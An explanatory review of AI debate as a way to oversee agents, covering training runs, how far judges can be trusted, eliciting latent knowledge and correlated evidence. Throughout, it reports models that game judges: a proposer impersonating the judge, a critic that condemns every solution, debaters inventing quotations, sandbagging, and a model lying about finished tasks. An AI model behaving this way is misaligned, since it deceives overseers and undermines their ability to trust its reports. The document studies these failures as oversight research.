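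If one speech led to an average confidence of 70% and the other to 50%, the target was 80%. The standard method would have recorded only that the first speech was better.

After training, the model beat its starting version in 82.5% of debates, and the judge's accuracy on 433 questions rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained consultants, which became more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

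What the models learned may explain the difference. The trained debater quoted 96% more words from the story than it did before training. The trained consultant seems to have quoted less, and 98% of the quotations in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with GPT-4o, which was not used in training (a correlation of 0.98). The correlation for consultants was 0.51, so they had probably learned some tricks that worked mainly on the trained judge.

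Replies made little difference to judges' accuracy. Judges were as accurate after one turn as after two, and nearly as accurate (75% against 77%) when they read two consultants' cases side by side. The gain therefore seems to come from better evidence rather than from rebuttal. Better evidence would help the owner, but a reply settled the argument over the customer list.

### What assigning sides does to the result

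In both runs, each debater was assigned an answer to defend, so half of the debating was for wrong answers. This gives a clean test of the judge, who would be right half the time by guessing. It also means that training does not directly improve the model's answers. The run by Arnesen and colleagues only compared speeches that defended the same answer, so no comparison favoured a right answer over a wrong one, and the model learned to argue better for whichever answer it was assigned.

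A model trained this way on the owner's logs could write good cases both for and against the agent. If developers then trained a separate answerer on the winning answers, and the judge was right 77% of the time, 23% of the labels would be wrong. These errors would be systematic, because they would come from the questions on which a false case sounds convincing.

Letting both debaters choose their answers creates a different problem. Copies of one model often choose the same answer, and then they agree or argue about unimportant details. More recent runs avoid this by having a proposer give an answer and a critic attack it. The proposer chooses its own answer, so training on the verdicts can change which answers it gives.

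### A critic that attacked everything

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* discusses concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who used a proposer and a critic on competition mathematics. Both were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B judged whether each solution was correct. In the short version of the game, the critic replied once to the solution. In the long version, the proposer then answered the critique, and the critic gave the final reply.

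The proposer's solutions to unseen problems improved in every run. With the weak judge, both versions of debate did better than training without a critic, though not as well as training on the true answers. With a copy of Qwen3-30B-A3B as the judge, the four kinds of training gave similar results, probably because this judge was nearly perfect from the start.

The weak judge, meanwhile, got worse, rejecting more and more correct solutions after about 50 steps of the long version. The critic had learned to use harsh language to call every solution incomplete or inadequate. It had also learned to say in its first message that a solution seemed correct, then condemn it in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

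The proposer could still improve because training compared each solution with seven others to the same problem. If the judge approves 20% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, the right ones still score above average. But if the critic won every debate, all eight would earn the same reward and the proposer would learn nothing. The comparison between debate and the version without a critic is tentative, because the published curves come from a single run of each and the researchers had spent more effort on the debate prompts.

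A dishonest critic mostly doesn't matter if developers use only the proposer's first answer after training, as Google DeepMind's post on *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* points out. But a critic that attacks everything would be no use to anyone who also wanted a debate about that answer.

### Google DeepMind's run

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* reported the fullest test so far in August 2026. The proposer, Alice, and the critic, Bob, were the same Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model with different prompts. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a smaller model that stayed fixed throughout training. Alone, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems, which resembled those of a selective American mathematics competition. Alice's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon exceeded it.

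Each debate went like this:

1. Alice reasons privately, then writes a solution.
2. Bob reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads all three and votes on whether Alice's final answer is correct. It votes eight times, independently.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, r, and Bob's is 1 − r. If six votes go to Alice, she earns 0.75 and Bob earns 0.25.

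The researchers knew the true answers but used them only to measure progress. For comparison, they trained Alice with the judge and no critic, and also directly on the true answers:

| Reward comes from | Highest accuracy on unseen problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, with critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between training with the judge alone and training on true answers. The two-point gain is small but probably real. The researchers ran training three times without the critic and four times with it, and estimated a 99.87% probability that training with the critic had the higher peak. They note that this estimate is too high because they treated several attempts at the same problem as independent.

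Comparing peak accuracies also makes training without a critic look better than it would be in practice. Without a critic, accuracy peaked and then fell while the reward kept rising, whereas accuracy with a critic stayed near its peak. Knowing when to stop at the peak requires true answers to measure accuracy against, and someone training on the owner's question would not have them.

### How the judge held up

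The researchers tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (a × d − b × c) / √((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d))

Here a and b are the numbers of right and wrong solutions the judge approves, and c and d are the numbers of right and wrong solutions it rejects. Suppose 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge approves 65 of those and 15 of the wrong ones. Its accuracy is 80% and its MCC is 0.49. If training makes Alice more persuasive, so that the judge approves 69 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, its accuracy falls only to 72%, but its MCC falls to 0.20. The researchers counted a falling MCC as reward hacking.

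Without a critic, the judge's MCC fell steadily. Alice learned to add comments to solutions that impersonated the judge or an opponent, such as remarks that the judge was convinced. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of Alice's solutions contained such comments, and later almost all did. The solutions also included unjustified shortcuts and claims that problems were flawed. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

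With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer. Alice did not learn the impersonation trick, although she still took shortcuts and sometimes declared problems flawed. Bob learned to point out steps she had skipped, which often convinced the judge. He also learned to quibble over the wording of problems, but this rarely worked. At first Bob often conceded that a solution was correct, as one version of his prompt instructed, but the reward overrode that instruction and by the end he rarely conceded.

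An experiment with a fifth of the training problems suggests why hacking is so easy to learn. The model's mathematical ability carried over to unseen problems less well than before, but its ability to convince the judge carried over almost as well. The same trick can convince the judge on every problem, but the model has to work out the mathematics of each one separately. Similarly, a reassuring tone could convince the judge about any set of logs, but a debater would have to search the owner's logs to find the line about the customer list.

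### Word limits, weaker judges and an extra round

These results depend on a word limit for Bob's critiques. In preliminary runs without one, his critiques grew much longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words prevented this and gave similar accuracy. At 150 words, Bob used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated the game, but Alice's accuracy did not fall.

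With a limit of 150 words, a critic can quote the command that copied the customer list and explain why it matters, but can't show that an agent gradually became pushier over eight weeks. The researchers acknowledge that their limits can stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

The researchers also weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its assessments to 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem alone. This put it closer to the position of a judge who has not read the logs. The weakened judge was least reliable without a critic, more reliable with one, and most reliable when Alice could also reply to the critique. With that extra round, Alice's accuracy nearly matched her accuracy with the normal judge and a single critique. The extra round made no difference with the normal judge, which was already reliable without it.

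In debates with the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice replied in capital letters with accusations of her own. Verifying quotations would prevent the invented ones but not the false claims of misreading.

In another test, the researchers instructed Alice to give wrong answers. Her accuracy started much lower, but training raised it to about the usual peak because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false solution. The researchers say this is a mild test, since a prompt is easier to override than a learned goal.

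They also trained Bob, using true answers, to lead the judge to the correct verdict, but it improved only slowly. When they rewarded Bob just for classifying solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so quite well. A critic can therefore detect that an answer is wrong and still struggle to convince the judge.

### Does the critic need training?

These training runs are expensive to repeat, so Arcadia Alignment tried a cheaper substitute on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. For each one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. A weaker model then scored the resulting debates.

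The method, called best-of-N, picks the highest-scoring of n randomly drawn solutions. Like training, this makes solutions that please the judge more common, but it leaves the model's weights alone. If rank 50 is the best of the 50 solutions, the chance of ending up with the one at rank k is

(k / 50)ⁿ − ((k − 1) / 50)ⁿ

Every solution has a 2% chance of being chosen when n = 1, but the top solution's chance rises to 18% when n = 10. The same procedure can strengthen the critic by picking the critiques that lower a solution's score most. Solutions are then compared by their scores after that criticism.

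Without a critic, selection on the programming problems made solutions more convincing but less often correct. Adding a critic reversed this. Also adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on programming problems and puzzles, but lowered it on proofs. Picking the most damaging critiques made almost no difference compared with picking them at random, although the experiment was too small to rule out a modest effect.

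This conflicts with results from Google DeepMind, where preliminary runs with a fixed critic did no better than runs without a critic. The researchers there concluded that the critic has to learn alongside the proposer. The two findings could both be right, because picking the best of ten solutions works on one question at a time and so cannot develop a trick that fools the judge on every question. Thousands of training steps can develop such a trick, and a fixed critic may be unable to counter it. Arcadia Alignment lists this as a limitation and plans to compare its method with full training runs.

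### What nobody has trained for yet

The four training runs split into two groups that have little in common:

| Run | What the judge sees | Who chooses the answer | What improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Arguments and quotations | The experimenter | Judge's accuracy, by 4.6 points |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Arguments and quotations | The experimenter | Judge's accuracy, by 4 points |
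| Wells and colleagues | The whole problem | The model | The model's answers |
| Google DeepMind, 2026 | The whole problem | The model | The model's answers, by 2 points over no critic |

The owner's case combines the hidden text of the first two runs with the freely chosen answers of the last two. Nobody seems to have published a run with both. Guan and Hou came close with prover-estimator debate on QuALITY, but their estimator could see the passage, and neither side learned much. Short stories may also be too easy now, since GPT-4-Turbo could answer most of Khan and colleagues' questions when it read the stories itself.

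Training on mathematics cannot separate the three things that matter in the owner's case. A person with enough time and skill to check a solution would reach the true answer, so a model that learns the truth also learns the informed judgement. With the logs, the truth and the informed judgement can differ, as they do over the backup server that is never explained in the logs, so a run on mathematics cannot show which of them a model would learn.

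The judge in the Google DeepMind run could also solve two-thirds of the problems without help, which gave it some protection against bad arguments. A judge model for the logs would have only verified quotations to rely on. The researchers list long documents and coding agents' records among the tasks for which developers most need methods like debate, because these tasks have no labels. They expect persuasive but false arguments to be harder to detect where no objective answer exists.

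### What a convincing run would have to show

Buhl and colleagues set out in 2025 what developers would need to establish before relying on a model trained with debate. Their case concerns an AI system that does research inside an AI company, and it rests on four claims. Applied to the logs, they would require the following:

| Claim | What a run on agent logs would have to show |
|---|---|
| The model has learned to play the game well | Neither debater could win much more often with a different strategy |
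| Playing well means being mostly correct | On logs short enough to read, the model's answers match those of people who read them |
| The model stays honest in use | Its error rate does not rise on new logs |
| The setting can tolerate some errors | A few wrong answers cannot do serious harm |

There is some evidence from mathematics for the claim about good play. Google DeepMind's researchers matched each version of Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of the other. Both improved at first and then levelled off, Alice about 40% of the way through training, and the researchers saw no clear sign of cycling. This suggests that training had settled, but both debaters might have settled on mediocre strategies.

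One reason for that could be exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately holds back during training. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found that models specially trained to resist reinforcement learning in this way could do so. Buhl and colleagues suggest training one debater against a frozen opponent. They also suggest giving a trusted model many attempts at each argument and picking the best. If these beat the trained debater's arguments, the debater was probably not doing its best. Another of their suggestions is to train a separate model to predict how much reward untried strategies would earn.

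Developers usually cannot check directly whether a model is correct, so Buhl and colleagues compare it with an imaginary procedure in which people consider every possible argument and counterargument and judge each line of debate to its end. For the owner's question, developers could instead use the informed judgement as the standard, because they can measure it on short logs.

Buhl and colleagues leave value judgements out of their case because they expect people to be less biased about technical questions. The owner's objections would depend partly on value judgements, so the case would not cover them without further work.

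The proposal to continue debate training while the model is in use could work for a company that checks the logs of thousands of businesses. The company would then have to show that the remaining errors are tolerable. If 5,000 customers each receive one answer and 1% of answers are wrong, about 50 customers would receive a wrong answer. That might be acceptable if each error does little harm, but it may not be acceptable to an owner whose customer list has leaked.

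For important outputs, Buhl and colleagues suggested holding several debates and accepting the output only if it passes all of them. A false all-clear with a 20% chance of surviving one debate would have a 0.8% chance of surviving three if the debates failed independently. But copies of one model that overlook the same line would fail together, so the real figure would be higher. Buhl and colleagues concluded that the overall argument was not strong with the techniques of the time.

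### What it would cost

No published run has used contexts close to a million words, but the figures from Wells and colleagues allow a rough estimate of what one would cost. They put the cost of 100 training steps, each with 512 debates, at about $250, or half a cent per debate. They paid $0.12 per million tokens for the model to read and $0.36 per million to train on the same text.

If both debaters read the whole context, and training covers it for both, every million tokens of context adds $0.96 to a debate. For 51,200 debates, this gives:

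| Context | Tokens | Added cost per debate | Added cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average QuALITY story | 5,159 | $0.005 | $250 |
| 1 million words | 1.33 million | $1.28 | $66,000 |
| The owner's logs, 3 million words | 4 million | $3.84 | $197,000 |

These estimates are low because they assume that a token costs the same in a long text as in a short one, although the computation per token grows with length. They also assume that the model can take in 4 million tokens at once, and they use the prices of a fairly small model. A model ten times as expensive would bring the cost to about $2 million. Researchers seldom get such a run right the first time, and trying four settings three times each would multiply the cost by twelve.

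Debate also takes longer to train than a single model. Researchers at Google DeepMind used only half of each batch to train Alice's solutions, and they cut each update to a quarter of its size to keep the two players stable.

The largest saving would come from having debaters search the logs instead of reading them in full. If each debater read only 100,000 tokens, the context would add about $5,000 to the cost of a run instead of $197,000. But a debater could miss important lines that its searches don't match, and training would then reward arguments based only on the lines it found.

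Human time would be a smaller expense. Collecting 5,000 verdicts to train the judge model would cost about $8,300, at four minutes per verdict and $25 an hour. However, Michael expects debate to need as much human feedback as the large-scale RLHF that companies already do. Paying someone to read a full log of 3 million words would cost $5,000, so the $197,000 for one run would buy only 39 informed judgements. That is too few to train a model, but it might be enough to show whether a trained model is often wrong.

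## Errors in human judgement and evidence that does not split into parts

If training with debate succeeds completely, the model always predicts the owner's informed judgement. It then predicts that the owner would object to the copying of the customer list, even if it has identified the outside server's address as a backup company's. The owner would surely rather be told about the backup company.

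Debate also might never produce such good predictions, however well the debaters play, because the judge considers a few passages at a time, and a person's opinions of the passages may not add up to their opinion of the whole.

### What a model knows and what people would say

Christiano described the first problem in 2020. A model that predicts what Alice will say next may represent what she is thinking, because that helps with the prediction. Developers can compare the prediction with what Alice says, but they can't check the model's report of her thoughts. If they reward convincing reports, the model can learn to say whatever the people scoring it will believe.

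In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization* (2021), Christiano called this the instrumental policy. Under the intended policy, the model honestly reports what it knows. The two policies give the same answers to questions that people can answer reliably, so training on those questions cannot distinguish them. They differ where people would be wrong. Suppose the owner's agent faked a log entry to hide a failed payment, and the model can tell from the timing of nearby entries. An owner who read every word might still miss the fake entry. In that case, the model would report it under the intended policy but say that the payment went through under the instrumental policy.

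Another of Christiano's posts from that year, *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, gives two reasons why training might favour the instrumental policy. One is that the policy may be simpler. A model that already predicts people only has to look up its prediction of what they would say, while an honest model needs rules for translating everything it knows into ordinary language. Christiano's illustrative figures were 1,000 bits of extra complexity for the instrumental policy and 10,000 for the honest one. The other is that people make mistakes. If 2% of 50,000 training labels are wrong, a perfectly honest model loses reward on 1,000 of them, while a model that predicts the labellers loses none.

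Christiano reported that many optimistic machine-learning researchers expected capable models to learn honesty anyway, because answering as well as one can seems more natural to learn than predicting what a particular group of people would say. Christiano did not claim to have refuted this argument, but wanted to find the simplest case in which it would fail.

When the target is the informed judgement, the developers have asked the model to predict people. *Eliciting latent knowledge* calls a model that does this a human simulator, and one that reports its own knowledge a direct translator. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* contrasts them using two situations that look identical to a person, but a diamond is still in its vault in only one of them. The human simulator answers that the diamond is there in both cases, while the direct translator gives different answers. The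 same page suggests rewarding models whose answers vary more, although a model could also earn that reward by varying its answers for no good reason.

### How much a better-informed judge helps

The gap shrinks if the people who supply the labels know more. *Eliciting latent knowledge* describes a vault camera with 100 software vulnerabilities that a person could think of. Someone uses number 9 to tamper with the camera and then labels the result. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 sees nothing wrong, so a model that predicts the observer gives the wrong answer and loses reward. Researchers could do the same with logs by planting an incident themselves, because they would already know what happened.

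This works only for incidents that somebody can think of. A model that learned to check all 100 vulnerabilities would make no mistakes in training, but it would still miss an attack that relied on physics nobody understands. AI assistants could teach people the physics, and debate is one proposed way to keep such assistants honest. *Eliciting latent knowledge* assumes for the sake of argument that this teaching works as well as it possibly could, and still finds a gap, because ordinary training may pick up a fact with much less compute than any process that has to explain the fact to people. For example, a system that can explain why a protein folds into its shape might take far more compute to train than one that only predicts the shape. Developers who insisted on explanations would then fall behind those who did not.

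Christiano concluded in 2020 that debate was unlikely to be a complete solution, for much the same reason. In 2025, a critic made a related point about the safety case by Buhl and colleagues, which requires that debaters never hold back. The critic argued that guaranteeing this in the worst case would be nearly as hard as getting a model to tell people everything it knows.

One reason for hope is that people can examine a model, so they may not have to rediscover what it knows. *Eliciting latent knowledge* compares this to receiving the source code of the universe from aliens. Working out the code from scratch might take tens of thousands of years, but finding the parts that correspond to everyday objects might take only a few years. Rohin Shah, replying to Christiano in 2020, thought that what a person would say after long reflection was at least partly within reach, because human reasoning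 seems to keep working when people continue it.

Christiano's own partial remedy uses two labelling methods. In the simple one, a person answers a question. In the complex one, a team does its best to find the truth using recordings, answers from many people and help from AI systems. Training includes some cases where the simple method went wrong and the complex one caught the error, so a model that just predicts the simple method's answers loses reward.

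Those cases would not help if honesty still took 9,000 more bits to specify than predicting what people would say. So Christiano proposed training one model to give both answers, the truth and what people would say, and requiring them to agree on examples where people are reliable. Specifying both would take 11,000 bits. But most possible models of human speech would fail the agreement test, and ruling them out reduces the bits needed to learn how people talk by about 10,000. The pair then takes about 1,000 bits, the same as predicting people alone. Christiano described the assumptions as "somewhat-heroic" and expected few of the details to survive.

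The owner's case is easier than the vault in one respect, because the gap between prediction and truth matters only for facts, such as who owns a server or whether an entry is fake. A debater can often close that gap by telling the judge what to look for, if the evidence is in the logs and a person can follow it.

### Errors that judges share

A debate can end with a person's answer to a small question, and that answer may be wrong. Buhl and colleagues therefore list "good human input" among their assumptions, meaning that people, or the models that simulate them, reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions that come up in debates.

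Asking more people helps if their errors are independent. If each judge has a 60% chance of being right, a majority of 101 judges is right about 98% of the time. But if a question is misleading, so that each judge has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority is wrong about 98% of the time, because adding judges reduces random error but not the error they share.

Irving, who now works at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), proposed a way to tolerate such errors in 2025 without knowing where they are. It starts from the human oracle of the earlier proofs:

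H: X → ΔY

Here X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers, since people's answers vary. The procedure M consists of asking H a vast number of small questions and combining the answers. Nobody could run M in full, so debate serves as a shortcut to its result. The scheme therefore depends on M(H) being safe.

M can handle noise by asking the same question several times. If H is consistently wrong about a question, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions, which is much harder to arrange. Irving therefore begins with a simpler procedure, N, which would be safe if H made no errors, or perhaps only random ones. He then assumes that H is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions drawn from some distribution μ, and changes the debate to allow for that many errors. Debater A tries to establish a claim, debater B tries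 to refute it, and B has an extra power:

1. B chooses a rule, R, that marks questions on which people might be wrong.
2. R may mark at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. If the debate puts a marked question to a person, B can replace the answer with any other.

With perfect play, A wins exactly when it has an argument that would survive errors in any fraction ε of the answers.

This requirement may be too strict for the customer list. Suppose μ covers a million questions about the logs, all equally likely, and ε is 0.1%, so B can override 1,000 answers. If 90% of the agent's emails were polite, A can still show that most of them were. But the claim that the agent had no permission to copy the list might rest on five answers, and B can override them all. A commenter raised the same difficulty using the example of an oracle that correctly answers whether any given program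 will eventually stop. If B can choose R after learning which program the debate is about, B can override every relevant answer, because those answers are a tiny fraction of the total.

Irving acknowledged that choosing μ is also difficult. It could describe the questions people normally face, or the questions that trained debaters put to them. Debaters might learn to end on strange questions that people answer badly. These could all fall within the small fraction of normal questions that people get wrong, so a low error rate on normal questions would offer no protection. Developers can observe which questions the debaters ask, but they would still have to assume that people answer nearly all of them correctly.

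The rule R is also too large to write down. Irving would replace it with a saved copy of B. The copy would output whether it would reject a given question, then be reset to its saved state. Developers could test the copy on random questions from μ to check that it does not reject too many. The copy would need to have determined in advance which answers to distrust throughout the debate, and Irving did not know how to avoid this requirement.

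When asked how anyone could set ε without knowing the true answers, Irving suggested two methods. Where teams with more time and expertise can get better answers, developers can compare ordinary answers with theirs. Otherwise, they could raise ε until debate stops being useful and then lower it slightly. The second method finds the largest error rate at which debate is still useful, but people's actual error rate might be higher.

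### Questions that have no answer key

For some questions, there is no expert team to consult. Wei Dai, who has written about how people make philosophical progress, raised this problem with AISI's researchers in 2025. In a debate, someone might face a question unlike any they have considered before, and they might give a confused answer or need a long time to think. A debater might also find an argument that works on people the way a jailbreak works on a model.

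Irving broadly agreed, and hoped that debate could at least output uncertainty on questions too far from familiar ones. He also suggested turning parts of a subject into code or proofs, which would leave fewer questions for people to answer.

Dai doubted that this would work for philosophy. Decision theory and Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, had both looked promising as formal solutions but turned out to have flaws on closer examination. Irving compared them to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but useful within known limits. Even if AI systems discovered a better theory that they could not explain to people, they might show that a question lay outside the limits of the old one. People could then decline to rely on the answer. This would restrict what people could use AI for, but Irving thought that might be acceptable unless they were competing with systems that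 had no such restriction.

Dai replied that nobody can say exactly where the existing philosophical theories hold. He also worried that people easily accept bad philosophical arguments and are then hard to talk out of them. He thought human philosophy might make progress if left alone but was probably too fragile to withstand much pressure from systems optimised to persuade. Irving put less weight on these worries but did not dismiss them.

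Another participant separated questions whose answers take a lot of work to find from questions that have no answer until people deliberate and decide what they want. They put ethics in the second group and considered it a separate problem from making debate work. That separation is hard to maintain here, because what the owner would mind is partly an ethical question. Suppose the agent read an employee's private messages to trace a missing parcel. If the owner would condemn this after reading about the employee first, but excuse it after reading about the customer first, there is no single informed judgement to predict.

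Researchers could test whether order affects people's verdicts by giving them the same short log with its separate threads in different orders. If the order often changed the verdict, a good prediction would have to be a probability, or a statement that the owner could reach either verdict. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests that when an AI system recognises a persistent disagreement, it can fall back on an action that is reasonable on either view, or wait while people think further.

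### Ten excerpts or one

Judges can also go wrong when every passage they read is genuine and they understand each one correctly. Suppose A claims that the owner approved sending out the customer list, and quotes ten log entries. Each entry makes approval twice as likely relative to no approval. If the entries are independent, the judge can multiply their effects:

2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,024

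If ten entries are independent and each doubles the odds that the owner approved, a judge who began with even odds should end at 1,024 to 1, a probability of 99.9%. But the agent may have written "owner approved" in its notes once and copied the phrase into nine later notes. In that case, the ten entries are one piece of evidence, and the odds are 2 to 1, or 67%.

The judge rarely knows which case applies, and even a small suspicion of copying makes a large difference. Suppose each independent entry would point to the truth two times in three. The table shows how the odds after ten agreeing entries depend on the judge's initial confidence that they are independent, if the only alternative is that all ten are copies:

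| Initial confidence that the entries are independent | Odds of approval |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2 to 1 |
| 50% | 2.1 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.5 to 1 |
| 99% | 7 to 1 |
| 99.9% | 51 to 1 |
| 100% | 1,024 to 1 |

The odds fall so quickly because, even if the owner had approved, ten independent entries would all support approval less than 2% of the time. Copies always agree, so agreement among all ten suggests copying. The table also assumes that nobody chose the entries for their content. Debaters do choose them that way, and in 3 million words A could probably find ten favourable entries whether or not the owner had approved.

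Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, argue that existing methods of scalable oversight, including debate, have no good solution to this problem. They consider AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. Ten papers might each give evidence that a new model is safe while relying on the same mistaken theory of how models behave. The uncertainty stated in each paper could be correct, but a reader who treated the papers as independent evidence would still be far too confident that the model is safe.

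The steps of a debate usually form a deductive argument, but here each step produces a probability, and the combined probability depends on how the steps are related. As with the statements in Z, checking every pair of steps may not reveal these relationships. Bowkis and colleagues add that some steps will require judgement, such as deciding how much evidence an experiment on one model provides about another.

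Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-generated evidence to be more correlated than errors in human evidence, because copies of a model share weights, training data and mistakes. Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice, so the remaining errors tend to be ones they miss. Bowkis and colleagues also cite an OpenAI test in which GPT-5.5 lied about having completed impossible coding tasks in 29% of samples, and ten notes that repeat such a claim are no better as evidence than one.

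The protocols designed to resist obfuscated arguments offer a partial answer. They allow for correlated errors, but only by assuming the worst case. In the earlier example, nine pieces of evidence that were each 90% reliable gave a conclusion that was at least 82% reliable, however their errors were related. Ten entries that are each wrong a third of the time contain 3.3 wrong ones on average, so the same calculation shows only that the chance of five or more being wrong is at most 67%, which doesn't help the judge. A protocol could beat the limit that Li and colleagues proved only with more information about human judgements, and knowing which entries share a source might provide some.

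An opponent can often supply that knowledge. B could quote the agent's first note and show that the other nine repeat it word for word. This fails when the common cause leaves no trace in the text, for example when ten staff members all heard the same rumour by phone.

One commenter on the online summary of *Automated alignment is harder than you think* expected people to discount evidence they distrust, so that millions of AI-written papers might move opinion only as much as thousands of human ones. The main harm would then be wasted work rather than false confidence. Debate judges can also learn to be sceptical, although a judge who distrusts every quotation learns little from a debate. Another commenter had built prototypes of a display that shows which results share assumptions or data, but had not yet found a version worth using. A third pointed to the mortgage securities that failed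 in 2008. Analysts had used data from a period when house prices only rose to estimate how the securities' risks were related, and better arithmetic would not have revealed that the period was unrepresentative.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing how well models predict sets of related events, which would show whether they can combine such evidence. They also suggest having one agent condense a large body of research into a few new studies, and scoring these by how well a second agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. People would then have fewer related results to combine. Researchers could score a condensed log the same way, although it might omit the line about the customer list.

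### What could a debater quote about tone?

The claim that the agent gradually became pushier with customers rests on more small signs than a short list of quotations can include. Christiano gave the similar examples of sensing that Alice doesn't like you and sensing that some code will be hard to maintain.

B could quote the agent's three rudest emails, and A could reply with the three kindest. Most correspondence contains both kinds, so the quotes would tell the judge little. A random sample would be more informative. A program could randomly pair emails from the first week with emails from the last and remove the dates, and people could judge which email in each pair is pushier. If they chose the later email in 60% of 400 pairs, the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance. At 100 words an email, reading all the pairs would take about five and a half hours, which several people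 could share.

This turns a judgement about the whole into many small ones, but it leaves out the context of each email, which might excuse a curt reply. In other cases the parts look better than the whole. Thirty polite reminders to one customer in a month are harassment, even if each is acceptable on its own. B can point this out by stating the number of reminders, which a program can verify. But a count would not show that a joke stopped being funny when the customer's complaint became serious.

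Debaters could also make predictions about longer passages. B might claim that anyone who reads a randomly chosen 10,000 words from the last two weeks will find the agent dismissive. Testing this takes 40 minutes of reading, so the judge could do it in only a small share of debates, and debaters would not know in advance which ones. Such a test still cannot check a judgement that depends on remembering week one while reading week eight.

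Researchers can measure whether judgements of parts add up to a judgement of the whole. They could take 30 logs of 20,000 words each and have three people read each log in full, which would take 120 hours and cost $3,000 at $25 an hour. Other people would rate short pieces of the same logs without seeing the rest. A model would then predict the full readers' verdicts from the ratings of the pieces. If its predictions were about as accurate as predicting one full reader's verdict from another's, splitting up the logs would lose little. If it did well on questions about refunds and badly on questions about tone, developers would know to keep questions about tone out of debate.

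### Choosing and training judges

In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Amanda Askell describe debate as an amplifier. It might help good judges reach conclusions far beyond what they could reach alone, but debaters would learn to exploit the biases of poor judges. Irving and Askell suspected that a threshold of ability separates these outcomes, and they did not know whether people are above it.

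Irving and Askell hoped that researchers could find or train "superjudges" of debates by following the example of research on forecasting. Philip Tetlock's Good Judgment Project identified amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and remained better for years. Brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' results for a year or two, and the best forecasters did better still in teams. Researchers don't yet know whether skill at judging debates carries over from one subject to another, as it would have to if AI systems raise new kinds of questions.

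AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda, lists further remedies to try. All of them could be tested on logs short enough for other people to read in full, with those readers' verdicts as the standard:

| Remedy | A possible test |
|---|---|
| Select good judges | Choose the best third on one subject and see whether they are still better on another |
| Train judges | Give feedback to half of them at random, then compare the halves on new logs a year later |
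| Weight verdicts by confidence | Compare weighted and unweighted votes on the same debates |
| Pool several judges | See whether larger groups help on the questions most individuals get wrong |
| Let judges talk first | Compare groups that discuss a debate with groups that vote separately |
| Allow more time | Train one judge model on 1,000 four-minute verdicts and another on 250 sixteen-minute verdicts |
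| Let judges question the debaters | Allow questions in half the debates and record which ones change verdicts |
| Provide an AI assistant | Plant errors in its advice and count how often judges follow bad advice or ignore good advice |

Weighting and pooling mostly reduce noise. Weighting can increase error if judges are most confident where they share a bias. Michael and colleagues' judges were overconfident after debates. Training is more likely to correct a shared bias, but only if the people who design the feedback do not share it.

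AISI's agenda also warns that people find it hard to stay attentive when nearly everything they check is fine. This may matter for logs, since most agents will probably have done nothing objectionable. Researchers could mix planted incidents into the debates at rates of one in two, one in twenty and one in two hundred, and compare the share that judges catch at each rate. If judges caught a smaller share at the lower rates, developers could keep adding planted incidents to hold the judges' attention.

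Researchers can detect some shared biases without knowing the right answers. Irving and Askell cite an experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers about 5,000 résumés with names that sounded either White or African American. The name significantly changed the chance of a reply, although the résumés were otherwise identical. Irving and Askell suggest repeating the comparison with a few steps of debate, to see whether the effect shrinks when a debater can point out the bias.

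The same test would work on the owner's logs. Researchers could change the customers' names throughout a log and ask different people whether the agent had treated those customers fairly. If the verdicts changed with the names, at least some would be wrong. The researchers could then compare people who read the whole log with people who judged a debate about it. If debate reduced the effect of the names, its verdicts would predict full readers' verdicts less accurately, but the owner might still prefer them.
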